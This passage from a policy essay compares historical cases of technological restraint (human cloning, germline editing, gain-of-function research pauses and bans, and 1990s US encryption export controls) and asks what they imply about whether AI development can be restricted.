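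Still, these are a handful of anecdotes, mostly from people with something to sell or promote. When the anonymous biologist asked the grieving businessman for money, the businessman hesitated, and the plan stalled. Karpf himself thinks the arguments for cloning people were never very compelling, so he grants much of the rival explanation.

In-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory, is a useful comparison. Alexander notes that early IVF succeeded in only about 5% of treatment rounds, that doctors tried it on people before laboratory primates, and that many people condemned it. Patients still came and IVF spread, so disapproval and a low success rate are not enough to stop a technique that many people want. Cloning had a much smaller market, partly because IVF and donated eggs or sperm already gave most infertile couples a way to have a baby. It was also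 more dangerous. *A review of transgenic animal techniques and their applications* describes losses of cloned animals during pregnancy, at birth and for months afterwards. Parents who might want a healthy clone may be put off by the risk that it would die, so the technical difficulty explains some of the lack of demand.

Scientists also found an easier alternative for medical research. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes, and it did the same with human cells the next year. *Plasticity of Cells and Ex Vivo Production of Red Blood Cells* explains that this avoids both nuclear transfer and the need for human eggs, which are hard to obtain. The method cannot by itself produce a baby, so it did not replace reproductive cloning. But it removed much of the reason for laboratories to perfect human nuclear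 transfer, which might also have made reproductive cloning safer.

The balance between these explanations has probably changed over time. Until 2013, technical difficulty was almost enough to explain the absence of human clones, because nobody had reliably grown a cloned human embryo for even a week. Since the cloning of macaques was reported in 2018, a skilled and ruthless team could plausibly succeed after enough failures, but none has shown a result. Law, professional norms and weak demand must now account for more of the restraint. Their effects can't be separated using the historical record, because no country has combined legal permission and public funding with a safe technique. It would help to know how many patients would pay for a clone if cloning were as safe as IVF. If many would, the institutions Karpf describes deserve more of the credit.

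### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The closest parallel is a breach of the norm against germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted him and two colleagues, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. As of July 2025, according to The Guardian, he was still the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans.

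The court found that the group had forged ethics documents. This resembles the conduct Karpf considers unrealistic in WIRED's story, and it counts against relying on professional penalties alone. The case also suggests that technical difficulty mattered a great deal for cloning. He Jiankui could add an editing step to ordinary IVF with a widely available tool, whereas cloning an adult requires making an adult cell's DNA behave like an embryo's. One determined scientist was enough to break the norm where the work was easier. His imprisonment may have discouraged imitators, but it came after the girls were born.

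Investors have since begun to support germline editing openly. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Since 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so the companies could not simply open a clinic in the United States. But they have money and scientific staff, which Seed lacked, and more parents may want embryo editing than cloning. The norm against germline editing therefore faces commercial pressure that the norm against cloning never has.

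## Gain-of-function research: pauses that held for a time

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, is work that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of it is uncontroversial. Regulators care about the much narrower class of experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts, especially those that might produce a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. Virologists had already made a more transmissible bird flu before any government tried to stop them, whereas nobody is known to have cloned a person. The case therefore tests whether restrictions can hold back work that skilled people have already done and published.

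### Bird flu in ferrets

The H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Scientists feared it might evolve to do so. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had got a similar result with a different experiment. The US government funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Both teams wanted to find the genetic changes that let the virus spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them in nature (*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*).

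Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. The board had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December it advised the journals to publish only after removing "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research", though selected researchers would still have received the full methods. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded work in this way after submission.

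The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared in full later that year.

Nobody found out whether redaction would have worked, because the details became public when the board changed its mind, without any leak. There was a reasonable argument that it would have been futile, since Fouchier had announced the main result in Malta before the board saw either paper. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that all the mutations in his virus already existed in natural strains, though not all in the same one. But anyone who wanted to repeat the work still needed to know which mutations to combine and how, and the board had first wanted to withhold those details.

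### A promise of 60 days that lasted a year

In January 2012, while the board's first advice still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They also promised not to experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. The pause was supposed to last 60 days, but they extended it by almost eight months. Three of the leading researchers then called for it to end, because the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others." The whole group declared the pause over in January 2013.

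No law required the pause, and it bound only the people who had signed it, but it lasted a year, six times as long as they had promised. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, although a year is a short time in a scientific career and the signatories always intended to resume the research.

By then the United States was tightening its funding rules. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported that scientists faced new requirements for work on H5N1 and 14 other dangerous agents, while some researchers were resuming their experiments. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added a special review for projects likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. Such projects had to meet seven criteria, including that the virus could arise naturally and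 that there was no safer way to answer the same question.

Epstein considers the criterion about natural origin the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it protects people only from something the laboratory made.

### The funding pause of October 2014

A run of accidents in 2014 changed the debate about enhanced viruses, although none of them involved one. American government laboratories shipped live anthrax they thought they had inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. If the country's leading laboratories could make such mistakes, a laboratory might also let out an enhanced virus. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been properly assessed.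 Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was essential and could be done safely.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced its part in the pause in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned during this period, says the pause also covered relevant research that already had government funding.

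According to ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness, NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and asked the scientists in charge to check. The heads of funding agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reports that officials had still not decided what to do about "a handful" of flu and MERS studies when the pause ended. Presumably most of the 18 had won exemptions, finished or turned out not to be covered, so the pause stopped far less work than the number 18 suggests.

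The government used the pause to hold two international symposia, pay a contractor to study the risks and benefits, and get new recommendations from its advisory board. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*), the day the health department published a permanent review process. Experts welcomed it, though CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some still wanted to know how scientists should publish risky findings responsibly.

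### Four reviews in seven years

The new process applied to any project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could spread widely and cause serious disease. A committee above the funding agency had to approve each such project. Only four proposals were reviewed in the next seven years. The committee approved two that the 2014 pause had frozen, after changes meant to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It let a third go ahead without its riskiest parts and rejected the fourth in 2024.

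That number is surprisingly small. In a survey Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals, about 17%, said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several people may have answered for the same institution, but that would still leave dozens of institutions. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the research it was meant to catch. Privately funded research, which the rules did not cover, might also explain some of the difference.

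Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) cites a Vanity Fair article in which an anonymous NIH official put the futility argument more bluntly, saying that since the moratorium "everyone's gone wink-wink and just done gain-of-function research anyway." The official also said that banning gain-of-function research would ban all of virology. That is true only if the term is used broadly, and the pause never covered most gain-of-function research in that broad sense, so scientists who continued it were not necessarily evading the pause. At least two projects that the pause did cover waited until 2018.

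The most bitter dispute was over NIH money for the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses and tested the hybrids in mice that had the human version of the cell receptor the spike proteins attach to. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if a hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus.

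In a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul said that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review. NIH says the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. Whether the pandemic began in a market or a laboratory remains unresolved, so neither side of the argument about restriction can use the pandemic as evidence.

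### From extra review to a ban

In December 2022 Congress told the White House science office to set a single policy for federally funded research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy, published in May 2024, removed earlier exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, which Epstein finds hard to explain.

The policy could not directly regulate privately funded research, but in it the government asked institutions that received federal money to apply similar oversight to their other projects. Evans, an expert whom Zimmer and Mueller (2024) interviewed for The New York Times, thought this request would effectively limit privately funded scientists, because so many institutions depend on NIH. The policy would not cover a company or foundation laboratory that took no federal money.

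The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That week President Donald Trump issued an executive order that told agencies to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted more oversight, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts complained that its wording was so vague that it could cover fairly safe studies. NIH told researchers in May and June how it would suspend or terminate projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

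The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026 and forbids federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). If a project only might produce a dangerous result, an independent panel must first find that it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

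Successive policies have covered more and more kinds of experiment:

| Policy | Experiments covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 framework | Making H5N1 flu, and later H7N9, spread through the air among mammals | Extra review |
| 2014 pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | Creating or using an enhanced pathogen that is probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent, except in surveillance and vaccine work | Extra review |
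| 2024 policy | Creating or using an enhanced pathogen that could spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease, with no exceptions for surveillance or vaccines | Extra review |
| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of change to any biological agent, such as wider host range or resistance to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal money |

Enforcement in 2026 has mostly continued the 2025 suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the panel exists and the agency has issued detailed guidance. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for the panel and mid-November for the guidance, but another passage gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027.

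The ban doesn't cover private research. Institutions with federal life-science funding must report any such work they do with other money, but according to the policy, stopping it would take a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, so scientists may still design a dangerous virus on a computer, but they may not use federal money to build it.

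### Delay, movement and publication

The pauses delayed some work. Together, the voluntary pause and the funding pause covered about 50 of the 72 months from January 2012 to December 2017. During those months, American-funded scientists could not freely continue the kind of experiment that Fouchier and Kawaoka had done. The two projects that went to review in 2018 had waited more than three years.

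Delay alone does not necessarily make anyone safer. As an invented example, suppose ten projects would each run for five years, with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of releasing a dangerous virus. The total risk is about 10 × 5 × 0.0001, or 0.5%. If a pause makes all ten start three years later and nothing else changes, the total stays at 0.5%. If reviewers use the pause to find precautions that halve the yearly risk, it falls to 0.25%, and if they also cancel two of the projects, it falls to 0.2%. This is why the redesigned and rejected proposals matter more than the length of the pause. Delay can also help if scientists develop better vaccines or safer methods in the meantime.

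It is much less certain whether the work moved abroad, though it could have. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands and Kawaoka had a laboratory in Tokyo, so each could in principle have looked for another funder. The researchers who wanted to end the voluntary pause said that some countries were ready to resume before others. The American restrictions applied to foreign laboratories only through American grants, so they could not stop a foreign government from paying for the same experiment.

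But the fact that research took place abroad doesn't prove that the pauses sent it there. Kawaoka's Tokyo laboratory existed before the pauses. The Wuhan project is poor evidence too, because NIH was paying for it and had decided that the pause did not apply. To find out, someone would have to compare how many such experiments each country did before and after 2014, and trace where the scientists with frozen projects went. Epstein's history contains no such count, and the disagreement over definitions would make one difficult.

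Anyone can read the two ferret papers, and neither a funding pause nor the 2026 ban can withdraw them. The futility version of the objection is therefore right, at least about the experiments of 2011. The later restrictions limited who could get money to produce new results. A scientist who has read the papers still needs trained staff, a secure laboratory and funding for both.

This record refutes the strongest claim of inevitability, that scientists will always do whatever they can as soon as they can. Virologists who knew how to do the experiments and wanted to do them stopped for a year because they had agreed to, and some stopped for another three because their funder told them to. The record does not refute the weaker claim that somebody will eventually do the work. The first experiments came before any restriction, both pauses ended with permission to resume, and the 2026 ban is too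 recent to judge. Human cloning is a better example of work that has not happened, but gain-of-function research is better evidence that a government can control the timing and conditions of work through funding, and that this control weakens where other money is available.

### What scientists say the restrictions cost

Many microbiologists make a version of the self-defeat argument, that restrictions meant to prevent a pandemic leave the country less prepared for one. After the July 2026 announcement, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function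 Policy* (2026) reports similar fears about future outbreaks.

The surveillance argument goes back to the ferret experiments. If health agencies know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, they can look for them in samples from farms and wild birds. A pause delays the discovery of further warning signs. Vaccine researchers may also need to know which changes would let a virus escape existing immunity, and one way to find out is to make those changes. The 2026 policy allows the development of vaccines and treatments, but the changes it lists include weakening the effect of an immunisation. A vaccine laboratory's work could therefore go to the panel, which aims to finish each review in 90 days, or 30 in an emergency.

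These harms are plausible, but their size is unknown. Nobody has identified an outbreak that the 2014 pause made worse, though it would be hard to trace harm to an experiment that never happened. The harm also depends on what researchers could learn by other methods, and studying natural strains or harmless versions of a virus might provide much of the same information. The American rules of 2013, 2017 and 2024 all included a test of whether a safer alternative existed, but the 2026 policy does not. Scientists for Science replied in 2014 that the results of such research are often unanticipated, which makes its benefits hard to estimate in advance. This is true of most basic research, but Epstein argues that the hope of some unspecified benefit is not enough when an accident could start a pandemic.

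Critics have a better case against the breadth of the latest rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* excerpts a report in which Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suggests that the government wanted to discourage all infectious-disease research. Even Lipsitch thinks that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Yet if the count from 虎嗅网 is right, about 20 tuberculosis projects have been on hold since 2025, more than the total number of projects that NIH first flagged in 2014.

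## What the precedents show about AI

People who want to restrict AI cite technologies that scientists and governments have held back, such as human cloning. Those who think restriction is futile cite technologies that spread despite attempts to restrict them, most often encryption.

The best-known list of restrained technologies is in a footnote to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter argued that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies, and the footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

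Some of the examples are weaker than others. By March 2023 nobody was known to have cloned a person, but He Jiankui had already edited human embryos, and the United States had lifted its funding pause on gain-of-function research more than five years earlier. Eugenics is an odd example because several governments practised it for decades before it fell into disgrace. Still, the letter asked for a pause of only six months, and virologists had kept to a voluntary one for twice as long. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. The relevant precedents are therefore cases where people held off from a next step rather than tried to withdraw something already in use.

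The encryption precedent was in the news again in June 2026, when a US government export order took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline. *From PGP to Mythos* (2026) calls the US attempt to stop the encryption program PGP "perhaps history's most spectacular failure" of export controls. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of IT security and audit professionals, draws the lesson that "you can't create export controls on mathematics". *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a post by the security company Corgea, makes the same comparison but concedes that a model running on its developer's servers has a chokepoint that encryption never had.

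### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments and armies had nearly all the best methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages, and by the 1980s companies wanted such methods to protect their computer networks. American intelligence agencies feared losing their ability to eavesdrop. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015) recounts the resulting political fight, known as the Crypto Wars.

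The government's main tool was export law. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but until 1996 encryption products were on the US Munitions List, and a company generally needed the State Department's permission to sell them abroad. From 1992, mass-market software could be exempted from the munitions rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which was too few to be secure. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found such a key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key at the same speed would have taken roughly 2,700 years.

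The rules had exceptions for banks and, in practice, for the foreign branches of American firms. They also produced odd results. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing the code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but treated the disk as a weapon.

The Council's committee spoke to senior officials and concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built. Intelligence officials already accepted that they would lose ground in the long run.

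PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, made the delay much harder to maintain. Philip Zimmermann, a computer scientist, released it in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their files and email. People uploaded it only to American sites, but users abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators examined for three years whether Zimmermann had broken export law. He responded by publishing the program's code as a printed book, which a reader in any country could type back into a computer. In explaining why he wrote PGP, he said, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Mindplex later applied this form of argument to superintelligence.

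In April 1993 the White House tried a different approach with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls using a strong method that the National Security Agency had designed and kept secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Each call would also carry a block of data that helped investigators find the right key. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the government planned to order so many that it would become the standard.

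Only two of the 320 public comments on the idea were favourable, and a poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held when many others were on sale. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could disable the block of data meant for investigators and keep the strong encryption, so criminals could have used the government's own chip to keep investigators out. Later plans for private companies to hold the keys also failed.

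The Clinton administration relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. It took commercial encryption off the Munitions List in November 1996, and in September 1998 it agreed to let companies export 56-bit products without a licence. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government users. The bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes controls that remained, including a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales to foreign governments and armed forces.

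### Why the encryption controls failed

Encryption software had almost every property that makes a technology hard to restrict. The National Research Council pointed out that a disk holding it looks like any other disk, that it can be sent across a border over a telephone line, and that a single copy abroad can be duplicated any number of times for almost nothing. Demand was growing fast as business moved online. Users needed no scarce input, since an ordinary computer could run the program and the mathematics was in published papers. The government could forbid American companies to sell strong encryption, but it had no essential input to withhold from foreigners who wanted it.

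Foreign suppliers took advantage. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were as good as American ones. A group that campaigned for encryption helped pay for the survey, but the findings fit other evidence. A government advisory committee had described how Brokat, a German company about four years old, got its start by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and went on to win half the European market for internet banking software.

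The futility version of the objection was therefore right about encryption in the end, but less so at first. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. Most customers wanted encryption inside the software they already used, American companies made most of that software, and few foreign companies offered anything comparable. Free programs from the internet came with little support, and some of the foreign products were poor, including a British one that accepted single-character keys.

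The Council gave the controls only part of the credit. Encryption was not widely used in the United States either, where nobody restricted it, so lack of interest probably explained some of its absence abroad. The controls also never affected foreign governments that had their own codes. But the officials had wanted to delay the spread of encryption, and they seem to have delayed it by several years among ordinary businesses and individuals.

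That delay also left law-abiding people less secure. Because foreigners could download its browser, Netscape offered only a version with weak encryption for download and sold a stronger one to Americans in shops. Most Americans used the weak one because it was easier to get. In another case, intruders copied files from a multinational company's office in China, where export rules had hampered the use of encryption that would have limited the damage. The harm outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, which by then took only hours to break.

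These cases resemble the self-defeat version, though the fit isn't exact. The controls were meant to preserve eavesdropping, and weak products did help with that, so the controls were self-defeating only if judged by the security of the country as a whole. By the late 1990s many in Washington judged them that way. A majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and one study projected that they would cost the economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The government gave up partly because it could not stop strong encryption and partly because it had come to see strong encryption as useful. A government that gave up control of a dangerous AI model might not have the second reason.

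### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected counterexamples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. He found a surprisingly long list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many had considered them inevitable. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". States have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

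Maas doesn't attribute all of this to wisdom. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk, and infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons. For centuries nobody built mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. He concludes only that things other than technical failure can stop a technology, so law and politics have more opportunities to do so than pessimists assume.

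Maas also thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier for other technologies. Some abandoned projects would have taken many years to pay off and had nothing to sell along the way. Others belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, or met strong public aversion. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and several companies and countries are developing AI. Maas describes the essay as a work in progress and restraint as a backup strategy.

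The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, looking for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. This test excludes projects that were merely too expensive. It also excludes people who held back to protect themselves, although that motive could matter a great deal for AI if leaders come to fear losing control of it.

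By October 2023 the group had investigated only three cases, listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

- **Geoengineering**, or deliberately altering the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives from COVID-19, along with trillions of dollars. Ethics boards have made them very rare.
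- **Nuclear power** would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year to some of the countries that have held back from it.

Human genetic engineering is on a separate list of plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

The sums are enormous, but most of the money would not go to whoever made the decision. A laboratory that tested a way to cool the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and a drug company would collect only a small part of a faster vaccine's value to the public, whereas an AI company keeps the revenue from its model. Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, since a utility sells the electricity. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*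 attributes this to regulation that gradually made new plants uneconomical.

That essay uses the case to answer people who think only a global police state could stop AI. It argues that ordinary regulation has stifled one industry while the rest of society continued as normal. It also argues that "regulation to prevent innovation is much easier than regulation to prevent proliferation", because countries that ignore international rules rarely attract the best researchers but can copy a finished design. The essay admits that it starts from an intuition and that most of its evidence covers pauses of about 50 years. If the group's own estimate is right, restraint on nuclear power has also caused thousands of deaths, so a restriction can succeed and still be a mistake.

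Restraint can also alert rivals. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to stop colleagues from publishing research on nuclear fission, and some journals cooperated. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov noticed that papers on fission had become scarce, saw this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow to take the matter seriously. A government that restricts an AI system because of its military power likewise reveals to rivals that the system has that power.

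The same article describes a pause in biology that turned out better. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists voluntarily halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later added stricter rules. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The pause worked because it led to rules that scientists and residents could accept. According to the article, voluntary pauses are probably never enough without such rules.

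### How the choice of cases misleads

No list of cases can show reliably how often restraint succeeds. Maas explains why people tend to underestimate the rate. People remember the dangerous weapons that were built, but a weapon that never got past a proposal becomes an obscure footnote, if any record survives. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may wrongly assume that it could never have worked.

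Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. Some technologies are unused or rare because few people wanted them, which may explain much of the record on human cloning and, as the National Research Council recognized, part of the low use of encryption abroad before 1996. Countries can also claim restraint without practicing it, as the Soviet Union did when it signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them. Restraint can also end. A list of restrained technologies drawn up in 2017 could have included gene-edited babies, but the first were born in 2018.

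A hypothetical example shows how far these errors can distort a count. Suppose people strongly wanted 100 dangerous technologies, built 80 and held back from 20. If historians record all 80 but only half of the 20, they will count 10 cases of restraint out of 90, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%. If they also mistake 15 technologies that nobody much wanted for cases of restraint, they will count 25 out of 105, or 24%. Nobody knows the real size of either error, so we can't tell whether the historical record overstates or understates how often people hold back.

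AI Impacts reduces the second error by requiring evidence of a strong incentive. But it set out to find technologies that people resisted, so its list can't show how often people gave in to similar temptations. Likewise, a list of only failed restrictions, starting with the one on PGP, couldn't show how often restrictions succeed.

### Five cases compared

Asking which precedents AI resembles is more useful than counting them, which settles little. The entries below are rough judgements about the features that seem to have mattered most.

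| Case | Demand | Cost of copying | Scarce inputs | Capable actors | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Weak | High, because each attempt starts again | Human eggs, surrogate mothers, rare skills | A few teams | A secret birth is hard to find, but a DNA test can check a claim |
| Gain-of-function research | Moderate, mainly from scientists and public funders | Low for published methods, high for repeating the work | Secure laboratories, trained staff, grants | Perhaps dozens of institutions | Fairly easy through grant records, hard otherwise |
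| Encryption in the 1990s | High and rising | Almost nothing | None | Hundreds of companies and many individuals | Very hard |
| Existing open-weight models | Very high | Almost nothing | None for small models, a cluster of chips for the largest | Anyone with the hardware or the money to rent it | Very hard on private computers |
| Future frontier training | Very high, both commercial and military | High, unless weights or methods get out | Huge numbers of advanced chips, and power to run them | A handful of companies and states | Fairly easy for the largest sites |

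Existing open-weight models resemble encryption in nearly every column. A rule against exporting them would face the same difficulties as the rule against exporting PGP. The United States has already tried something similar, with a rule that included controls on model weights. Gomes recounts that the Commerce Department told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce it, and that open-weight models have since surpassed the capabilities it was meant to restrict.

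AI resembles encryption only in part. PGP ran on the user's own machine, whereas many users rent the largest AI models from companies that a government can regulate. An AI model also soon falls behind its successors, while a single release of an encryption program could serve users for years, because a better program added little once they had one that nobody could break.

Frontier AI training looks more like the technologies that have been restrained, because it needs scarce inputs, few actors can do it, and its sites are visible. By these measures it is easier to control than gain-of-function research, which can be done in an ordinary-looking building.

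But demand for frontier AI is far stronger than it was for cloning or enhanced viruses. Its developers are rich companies with paying customers, and political leaders such as Trump expect the winner of the AI race to gain a decisive advantage. None of the successful cases of restriction combined scarce inputs with commercial and military demand on that scale.

Nuclear weapons are perhaps the closest precedent. Military demand was intense, the materials were scarce, and states could detect much of the work. Most countries that considered building a bomb gave up, and only about ten have one today, but the countries that wanted it most, including the United States and the Soviet Union, all built it. This record is a considerable success if the aim is to keep the number low, but it would be a failure for a ban on superintelligence, whose supporters fear that a single uncontrolled system could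 be disastrous for everyone.

### What history can and cannot settle

One clear counterexample, such as the virologists' pause of 2012, is enough to refute the claim that restraint never works. PGP is likewise a counterexample to the claim that a determined government can always contain a technology.

Neither example establishes how likely restraint is to succeed with AI, because estimating that probability would require a fair sample of similar cases, which doesn't exist. The precedents also can't show that a restriction would last. Fifty years without a particular technology would be ample time to develop safeguards, but it wouldn't guarantee that the restriction would hold for the following century. Whether the benefits of restraint outweigh its drawbacks is a separate question, as nuclear power illustrates.

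Frontier training differs from encryption mainly because it needs so many chips. Better algorithms could reduce the number needed, making the two more alike, while demand for AI stayed just as strong.
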